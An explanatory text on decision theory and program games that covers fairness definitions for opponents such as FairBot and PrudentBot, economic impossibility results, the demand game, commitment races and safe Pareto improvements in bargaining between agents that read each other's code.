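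Critch extends this to pairs of programs that need not resemble each other. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit is k + G(length of the opponent's code), where G is increasing, so the program searches longer when its opponent's code is longer. If G grows fast enough and the encoding is efficient enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough.

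"Fair" here describes how a program responds to cooperation, and a program can be fair in this sense without being a fair opponent or playing well. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, but PrudentBot is not, because it requires a second proof. Limiting proof length also makes FairBot even less extensional. A player may get 0 even though it cooperates and PA can prove that it does, because the shortest proof exceeds the limit.

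Critch also uses these programs to argue against CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same time. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so causal reasoning favours defecting. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so no program can get the supposed gain from defecting.

### Requiring the other agents to be fair

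A later proposal on an online forum starts from problems that a definition of fairness should classify as fair. These include Newcomb's problem, whether or not the predictor has a 1% error rate, and a prisoner's dilemma against PrudentBot, even though PrudentBot considers how its opponent would treat DefectBot.

BlueEyedBot should not count as fair, because it behaves like FairBot towards players with blue eyes and defects against the rest. MetaBlueEyedBot should not count as fair either, because it attempts FairBot's kind of cooperation only with players who predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot.

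MetaBlueEyedBot is the difficult case because it never checks anyone's eye colour. Suppose there are two copies of FairBot, one with blue eyes and one with brown. BlueEyedBot cooperates with the blue-eyed copy, which cooperates in return, and defects against the brown-eyed copy, which therefore defects too. MetaBlueEyedBot can now tell the copies apart by their behaviour alone. To exclude it, a definition of fairness that requires opponents to respond only to behaviour must also restrict which behaviour counts.

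The proposal does this by making fairness recursive. It begins with a fair environment, which is a function, possibly involving chance, from the players' actions to their payoffs. An agent receives such an environment and a list of the players, and returns a probability for each of its actions. It then defines:

- a fair agent, whose choice depends only on the probabilities it assigns to outcomes in a finite number of fair environments, where any players who aren't in the original problem are themselves fair agents
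- a fair problem, which is a fair environment with one designated player, where all the other players are fair agents

DefectBot is fair because its action doesn't depend on any probabilities. PrudentBot's action depends on how its opponent behaves towards PrudentBot and DefectBot, so it is also fair if we treat a proof as a probability of 1. BlueEyedBot is unfair because its action depends on eye colour, which isn't the outcome of any game. MetaBlueEyedBot is unfair because its action depends on a game against BlueEyedBot, which isn't a fair agent.

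| Opponent | Same payoff for same action | Treats provably equivalent players alike | Recursive definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot, CooperateBot | yes | yes | fair |
| FairBot, PrudentBot | no | yes | fair |
| TrollBot | no | yes | fair |
| CliqueBot, BlueEyedBot | no | no | unfair |
| MetaBlueEyedBot | no | yes | unfair |

The definition gives the intended verdicts, but it also counts TrollBot as fair. TrollBot differs from PrudentBot mainly in that it rewards agents for cooperating with DefectBot, while PrudentBot punishes them for it. PrudentBot earns less than CooperateBot against TrollBot, so it isn't pointwise optimal on problems that are fair in this sense. Excluding TrollBot would require judging which treatment of DefectBot deserves a reward, and that comes close to building the preferred theory into the definition of fairness.

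The proposal's author also listed several gaps, the most serious being that nothing constrains the subjective probabilities. A programmer could write BlueEyedBot's prejudice into them, for example with an estimator that assigns zero probability to brown-eyed players cooperating. The program would then defect against brown-eyed players even though its decisions formally depend only on probabilities. Requiring the estimates to be accurate would block this example, but FairBot's estimates aren't always accurate either, since it treats some players that are certain to cooperate as defectors.

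The definition is also circular, because it defines a fair agent in terms of fair agents. One remedy is to rank agents by complexity, for instance by how many environments they can reason about, and to let each agent consult only outsiders of lower rank. Modal agents already follow a similar rule. The author worried that it might exclude agents that are interesting and well defined. For example, one program might check how its opponent would treat a second program, while the second checks how its opponent would treat the first. Each would have to rank below the other, which is impossible. A program described by Barasz and colleagues cooperates with anyone it can prove to be both cooperative and impossible to exploit. Its test concerns all possible opponents, so it doesn't even meet the requirement to consult finitely many.

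The author hoped, but had not proved, that there would always be exactly one consistent set of probabilities for the agents, as there is for the actions of modal agents. It was also uncertain whether requiring outsiders to be fair would stop every disguised version of BlueEyedBot.

### Earlier impossibility results in economics

Economists had asked a related question decades earlier, without a fairness condition. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) proposed modelling players as Turing machines, or idealised computers, that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play. He thought a rational player should be able both to exploit an opponent's mistakes and to play well against an opponent who reasons the same way.

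*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains why no procedure can meet this standard in every game. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose a deterministic procedure gave the best reply to every opponent's choice. If both players used it, each choice would be the best reply to the other. But whichever player lost would have done better to show the other side of the coin.

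In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved a more general result for games in which each player chooses once. A Turing machine can't always play the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even when it receives all the relevant information. The result still holds if all the machines are economic optimisers. That restriction concerns the opponents' competence and doesn't require them to be fair.

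These results don't directly refute the claim about fair problems, because a "best reply" holds the opponent's choice fixed. By that standard, DefectBot always makes the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma, though it gets 1 against FairBot while CooperateBot gets 2. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who simulates the first player and shows the other side of the coin is fair, since she responds only to that player's choice. Every deterministic player loses 1 to her, so none does worse than another, even though none makes the best reply. To make one theory do worse than another, the opponent would have to simulate one particular theory regardless of who was playing, which gives an ordinary diagonal problem.

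An agent may also be unable to find a best reply that exists. According to Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, in repeated games with discounted payoffs, every strategy that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed amount of memory) can play has a best reply that another automaton can play. But there may be no automaton that can work out which reply that is.

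Nachbar's own theorem concerns players who can't read each other's code. Two players repeat a game forever, each starting with beliefs about the other's strategy, updating them by Bayes's rule and maximising discounted payoffs. He assumes that they regard some set of strategies as conventional, such as all those below a certain level of complexity. The set must be neutral, which means, among other things, that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players symmetrically, and still contains a strategy after someone relabels its actions. We would like two things to be true of the players' beliefs:

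- if both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict how play will continue
- each player has a conventional strategy that is a best reply to her beliefs

Nachbar proved that no beliefs give both players both properties if neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than any alternative) and both are impatient enough. In Matching Pennies, the result holds however patient they are. It doesn't cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in each round.

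Suppose the conventional strategies in Matching Pennies are always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin each round. Someone who thinks all three possible should watch the first round and adapt. The first player, who wants to match, copies the second player's first move from then on. The second player plays the opposite of the first player's first move from then on. If both open with heads, the first player then shows heads forever and the second shows tails forever. Of the three conventional strategies, only coin-tossing could produce heads once and then tails, so the first player keeps believing that her opponent is tossing a coin, and she loses every round after the first.

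Adding more complicated strategies to the set doesn't help. For any deterministic strategy in it, neutrality ensures that the set also contains an opponent whose move is bad for that strategy in every round. A player who could learn to predict this opponent would want to change her strategy. If the set contains every strategy that a Turing machine can play, a player who gives each of them some probability has no computable best reply, or even one that stays close to best throughout the game. Nachbar claims only that these assumptions can't guarantee that learning succeeds, not that it must fail.

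His opponents are fair in the sense that they respond only to past actions. But his result, like Leike and Hutter's theorem, concerns players who don't know what they face, not a decision theory that starts with a full description of its opponent.

*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) shows that when each player knows the other's algorithm, an algorithm can play rationally if the game belongs to a certain class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Other restrictions on the games and opponents also work, but each needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational under all of them.

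Of these results, this one comes closest to an optimal player on a limited class of opponents. Canning limits the class by rationality rather than fairness, and as Nachbar points out, the limits include a rule for choosing among equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Programs that expect everyone to keep left do well among themselves, and so do programs that expect everyone to keep right. Each group plays rationally within its own class, but a program from one group will crash into a program from the other unless at least one of them can adapt.

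## Dividing a sum between agents that predict each other

Two people dividing a sum of money each want a different agreement, whereas two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to keep to matching sides. An agent who can predict the other agent perfectly may end up with less because of that ability.

### The demand game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a demand game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't know how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So she writes 9, and the agent foresees it and writes 1. (Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but Wei Dai believes he was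 the first to come up with it.)

If the human writes 9, the agent gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number. The human has a reason not to write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and might as well write 5. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that an agent can lose money by predicting better than its opponent.

This doesn't by itself count against the claim that UDT or FDT is optimal, because that claim compares agents in the same position, not the two players with each other. If the human writes 9 whoever she is playing, the problem is extensional, and no agent in UDT's position can get more than $1. But she chose 9 because she expected UDT to give way. Against a simple program that always writes 5, she might have written 5, and the program would then have earned $5 instead of UDT's $1.

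FDT's advice depends on whether its graph makes the human's number depend on the agent's decision function. If it does, an agent who imagines refusing to give way also imagines the human writing a lower number. But the human knows only one general fact about the agent, and it isn't clear whether that is enough to make her number depend on its decision function. The proof-based version of UDT doesn't have to settle this question. It can run the human's program to prove that she writes 9, so it can also prove that writing 5 pays nothing.

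### Agent Simulates Predictor

Dai describes Agent Simulates Predictor, which he credits to Gary Drescher, as a distillation of this kind of bargaining. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so she relies on general reasoning about how such agents behave. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

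1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether box B is full.
2. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but she can follow steps 1 and 2 in outline. She therefore expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves box B empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

A program that takes one box without any calculation gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can tell what it will do. The predictor is in the same position as the human who wrote 9, because she guesses without simulating anyone, and the agent treats her guess as fixed and adapts to it.

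Slepnev also produced a formal model of two agents that can predict each other. One does so with more computing power, and the other with stronger axioms, which prove that the first agent's axioms are sound. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses this model and compares two such cases. Proof-based UDT takes one box for good reasons in one case and takes both boxes in the other.

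Agent Simulates Predictor isn't extensional, because the predictor may fail to foresee one-boxing that follows a long calculation. But a definition of fairness that excludes this predictor also excludes any bargainer who judges simple opponents more accurately than complicated ones, as probably all bargainers do.

Early participants in the discussion blamed the failure on formal versions of UDT, which did not specify when the agent should stop thinking. Later proposals, including Dai's, try to set a stopping point by having the agent choose a policy after limited thought, before it works out what the predictor guessed, and then keep to it. If the policy is to take one box whatever it calculates later, the predictor can follow the short reasoning behind it, and the agent gets the million. In the demand game, an agent that decided early to write 5 would get $5 when playing against anyone who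 could foresee this and wanted to be paid.

One participant proposed a variant to test this repair, in which the agent gets nothing unless it first prints out a complete simulation of the predictor. An agent that has already settled on one box can run the simulation and ignore the result. In a harder version, the rules of the problem are encrypted and the simulation is the key. The agent doesn't know which problem it is in until it has run the simulation that causes the trouble, so it would need a policy for problems it hasn't read yet.

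Nobody has a principled way to decide how long an agent should think before it commits, either. The agent may commit to something foolish if it stops too early, but if it thinks for too long, it will already know the predictor's guess.

### Opponents who respond to stubbornness

Whether an agent should decide early to stand firm depends on whom it will meet. Suppose opponent A predicts well, and demands 9 from anyone who would yield to that demand and 5 from everyone else. Opponent B always demands 9. A player who yields to a demand of 9 writes 1, and a player who refuses writes 5.

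Yielding earns $1 against both opponents, while refusing earns $5 against A and nothing against B. If the player can't tell them apart and meets A with probability q, refusing earns $5q on average, so it is the better policy only if q is above 1/5. Neither policy is best against both opponents, so the choice depends on a prior, as it did for the imaginary theories scored by weighted averages.

But a decision theory normally starts with a description of the problem, which would reveal the opponent. Someone who refuses A and yields to B earns $5 from A and $1 from B, the most anyone can get from each. This works only if A ignores how the player treats B. Suppose opponent C demands $9 from anyone who would yield to B, and $5 from everyone else.

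| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to every 9 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse every 9 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Yield only to B | $5 | $1 | $0 |

Only a player who yields to B can get the $1 available from B, and only one who refuses B can get the $5 available from C. So no policy does best against both B and C, even if the player always knows which she is facing. Neither opponent refers to any particular decision theory, so this isn't a diagonal problem.

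It is less clear whether this pair of problems is fair. C responds to behaviour in a different game, as PrudentBot does in the prisoner's dilemma, so the 2017 definition excludes her. The recursive definition of fairness includes her because it allows opponents to base their actions on games against other fair agents.

C has an obvious motive for her behaviour, because if players yield to B, she can collect $9 by becoming B, for example by replacing herself with a program that always writes 9. A can do the same. Suppose half the opponents are A and half are B. A player who yields only to B earns $3 on average, while one who refuses everybody earns $2.50. But if every A notices that B does better and turns into B, yielding only to B earns $1. The proportions of opponents then depend on the player's policy, so she can't treat q as fixed when she chooses one.

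### Playing against oneself

No theory can guarantee its followers more than half the money against every opponent, because an opponent may follow the same theory. If it guaranteed each follower more than $5, two followers who met would receive more than $10 in total. Their shares could depend on who plays first, with the first player getting $9 and the second $1, but they would still average no more than $5. A player can actually guarantee herself much less than $5, because an opponent who writes 10 leaves her nothing.

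On its own, this limit doesn't rule out a pointwise optimal theory, which only has to do as well as its rivals in the same seat. But it does once B is among the possible opponents. Take any theory T:

- If T doesn't reliably yield to B, it earns less than $1 against B on average. A program that always writes 1 earns $1.
- If T reliably yields to B, then B earns $9 when T is the opponent. T averages at most $5 against itself.

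Either way, some rival beats T. A defender could exclude T as an opponent, but FDT's supporters especially want to include cases where both agents follow the same theory, since FDT agents cooperate with their copies in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Commitment races

If opponents yield to anyone who has committed to a high demand, everyone has a reason to commit first. In chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves.

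An agent moves "first" if she commits before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. In the demand game, the UDT agent effectively moves second because it simulates the human before it chooses. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they find out about one another, and so before they have thought much about what to commit to. They would do better if they all thought longer, but each gains by committing early. Choosing a policy after limited thought is one way to commit early, and Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once.

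The worst results come when two agents each make a commitment without knowing about the other's. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying such a commitment takes time, both AIs may make one before seeing that the other has.

Two agents can make incompatible demands even when each asks only for what it thinks is reasonable. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose there is $10 to divide,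 and the second player has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution is $5 each. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the first player gets twice as much as the second, or about $6.67 and $3.33. If the first player insists on $6.67 and the second on $5, their demands total more than $10 and they get nothing.

Kokotajlo presents these as strong claims that he holds weakly, and he isn't sure the problem is a big one. He answers the objection that clever agents would see the disaster coming by saying that they have to commit before they have finished thinking. A more optimistic 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent could escape the pressure by committing before it simulates the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might keep a small overlap between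 two commitments from escalating into disaster.

Another idea is to treat the choice of a decision theory as a move in the game. If Alice's theory tells her to give way to anyone who is visibly stubborn, Bob's best reply is to be visibly stubborn. If it instead tells her to reward Bob most when he visibly does his part in an outcome she thinks is good for both, his best reply is to do his part. But Alice and Bob may disagree about which outcome that is. They would also have to study each other before committing, which the race discourages.

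Which deals look good to an agent also depends on how much it knows when it commits. In an example from Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, an agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. It has control because the millionth digit of π is odd. Had the digit been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit.

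At even odds, the swap raises each agent's expected output of what it wants from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹. Once the digit is known, the paperclip agent can only lose by handing over control. As in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, whether it should do so depends on how much arithmetic it may use, and the staples agent has an incentive to argue for as little as possible.

### Programs that enforce a division

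Programs that can read each other's source code can make their commitments conditional on each other's, so they needn't race to commit first. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that many outcomes can then be equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, state the general form of his result and several later ones. Programs can reach in equilibrium any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what she could guarantee on her own, which is zero in the demand game.

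To divide the money 7–3, both players submit this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    write 7 if I am player 1, and 3 if I am player 2
otherwise:
    write 10
```

Anyone who submits something else gets nothing, so neither player gains by switching. The same construction works for 9–1, for 5–5 and even for the wasteful 2–2. Since the theorem supports every division, it can't be used to choose among them. If player 1 submits the program for 7–3 and player 2 submits the one for 4–6, both write 10 and get nothing.

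*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen to players who each make the best choice given their beliefs. Two people want to meet, and each has an assistant who names a time slot. If the assistants name different slots, neither person gets anything. If they name the same one, slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

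Suppose each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot, except against a program that never gives way. The best reply is then a program that never gives way. Both people submit one, so they never meet. The programs could read each other, but each person had to choose a program before seeing the other's.

### Accepting unequal offers some of the time

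Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that lies between always yielding and always refusing. If someone proposes to keep $6 of $10 and you think an even split is fair, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so she gains nothing by asking for more than half. In general, you accept a demand for d dollars, where d is more than 5, with a probability just under 5/d.

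The values for demands above 5 are upper limits, which the rule stays just below.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| 8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The demand game has no offers to accept, but an agent who predicts that the other will demand 6 can still apply the rule by demanding 4 with the same probability and 5 otherwise.

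If opponent A wants to earn as much as possible, she will demand 5 from someone who follows this rule, just as she would from someone who always refuses. Against B, the rule earns about $0.56, which is less than yielding earns but better than nothing. When the player can't tell A from B, the rule beats yielding if

5q + (5/9)(1 − q) > 1

which holds when q is above about 1/10. Outright refusal needed a probability above 1/5.

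"Fair" here describes a division of money, not a decision problem. B's demands are very unfair, but a game against B is still a fair problem, because everyone who writes the same number gets the same amount.

The rule requires the responder to have a standard of fair division. It works best when the proposer shares that standard, but it still limits the losses when they disagree. Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks she is entitled to $6.67, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky example, while the responder's standard is the Nash solution of $5 each. They reach agreement just under 75% of the time, so the proposer expects nearly $5 and the responder nearly $2.50, whereas both would get nothing if each insisted on their own figure.

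The rule also requires the responder to turn down $4 and get nothing about one time in six. Like refusing to pay a blackmailer, this makes sense as a policy but looks wasteful once the offer has been made. It also deters only people who know about it in time. A defender of the rule argued that no rational agent would commit to threatening someone who follows it. One critic replied that the agent may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the other side to follow a different policy, in which case it would behave like B.

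### Making disagreement cheaper

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced a different approach in 2022, called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would otherwise have played. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would go to war over a territory tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This avoids the war without requiring the parties to agree on who deserves the territory.

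The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent adopts a new goal so that people who want to threaten it can target that goal instead of its original ones. If they carry out the threat, they do less real damage.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate a more recent method with a version of chicken. The row player's payoff comes first.

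| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding is always worse for the column player than swerving, so we can assume she never concedes. The players agree in advance to play a token game in which each names "dare" or "swerve". Binding commitments then determine what they do in the real game and who pays whom.

| | Token dare | Token swerve |
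|---|---|---|
| Token dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the row player names "dare" and the column player names "swerve", they play those moves, for payoffs of 8 and 0, and the row player then gives the column player 3. If both name "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

Every payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so if people play games with the same structure in the same way, they will name the tokens that match what they would have done in the original game. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. This result depends on binding commitments and on the assumption that the players will play both games alike. They don't need to share a standard of fair division, or even a guess about who would have swerved.

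This method can't improve the demand game, even if the players may pay each other. The 9–1 and 5–5 divisions already use all the money, so they have to stay as they are. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by a constant and adding another constant can keep her 9 at 9 and her 5 at 5 only if it leaves all her payoffs unchanged. The same is true of the second player, so both still get nothing if their demands clash.

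Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a similar result for two-player games in which players may also destroy some of their own payoffs. No improvement of this kind exists if the game still has two different Pareto-optimal payoff pairs after we remove the dominated actions.

They get around this by adding an outsider, to whom the players sell a contract that pays according to the token outcome. An improvement then exists under mild conditions, essentially whenever the players' total payoff varies between outcomes. The demand game meets that condition, since the total is $10 after a full division and nothing after a clash. In computer experiments on random games, payments between the players also made improvements much more common and larger.

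Finding an improvement can be hard even when one exists. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied three kinds of commitment that the players can verify afterwards. They found efficient algorithms for some cases and proved that others are computationally hard. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how to use assumptions about how people's play in one game corresponds to their play in another to infer that one game safely improves on another.

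DiGiovanni and colleagues change only the outcomes that go wrong. Each player submits an ordinary program wrapped in a renegotiation routine:

1. Check whether the other program also has a renegotiation routine. If it doesn't, act as the ordinary program would.
2. Work out what the two ordinary programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, compare the sets of better outcomes that each side would accept.
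4. If the sets overlap, play an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, play the original outcome.

In the scheduling example, two people whose programs insist on different slots could both accept slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing. But the players also have to agree on which improvement to make, and this can lead to the same dispute again. If both demand 9 in the demand game, one may renegotiate only to 7–3 and the other only to 3–7.

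DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will still accept enough to secure the "Pareto meet minimum", which is each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they prefer the more accommodating of two programs when they expect the same payoff from both. The guarantee doesn't require a shared standard of fair division, because a player who accepts this minimum gives up nothing she could have hoped to keep.

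The guaranteed payoff is 1 in the scheduling example but zero in the demand game, because 10–0 and 0–10 are both efficient there. A player who clashes in the demand game already gets that minimum. The guarantee would help if clashing were worse than giving the other side everything. For instance, if each player lost $5 in a clash, renegotiation would save each of them at least $5. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, since under some beliefs the players get no more than the minimum.

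Renegotiation also makes an opponent less fair as an environment, because the routine runs only if the other program has a recognisable format. A program that would act the same way but has a different format may get less. CliqueBot's test was stricter, since it required identical code.

Another difficulty is that players may demand more if they expect to lose less from a disagreement. Suppose a player can either take a certain $5 or demand $9, and the other side accepts the demand with probability r. If both players get nothing when the demand is rejected, demanding $9 is better only when r is above 5/9. If they would instead renegotiate and get $3 each, it is better whenever r is above 1/3. The other side can foresee this and may refuse to renegotiate unless it is sure that the prospect of renegotiation hasn't raised the demand. DiGiovanni lists two possible versions of this condition and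 leaves open which one the other side would insist on.
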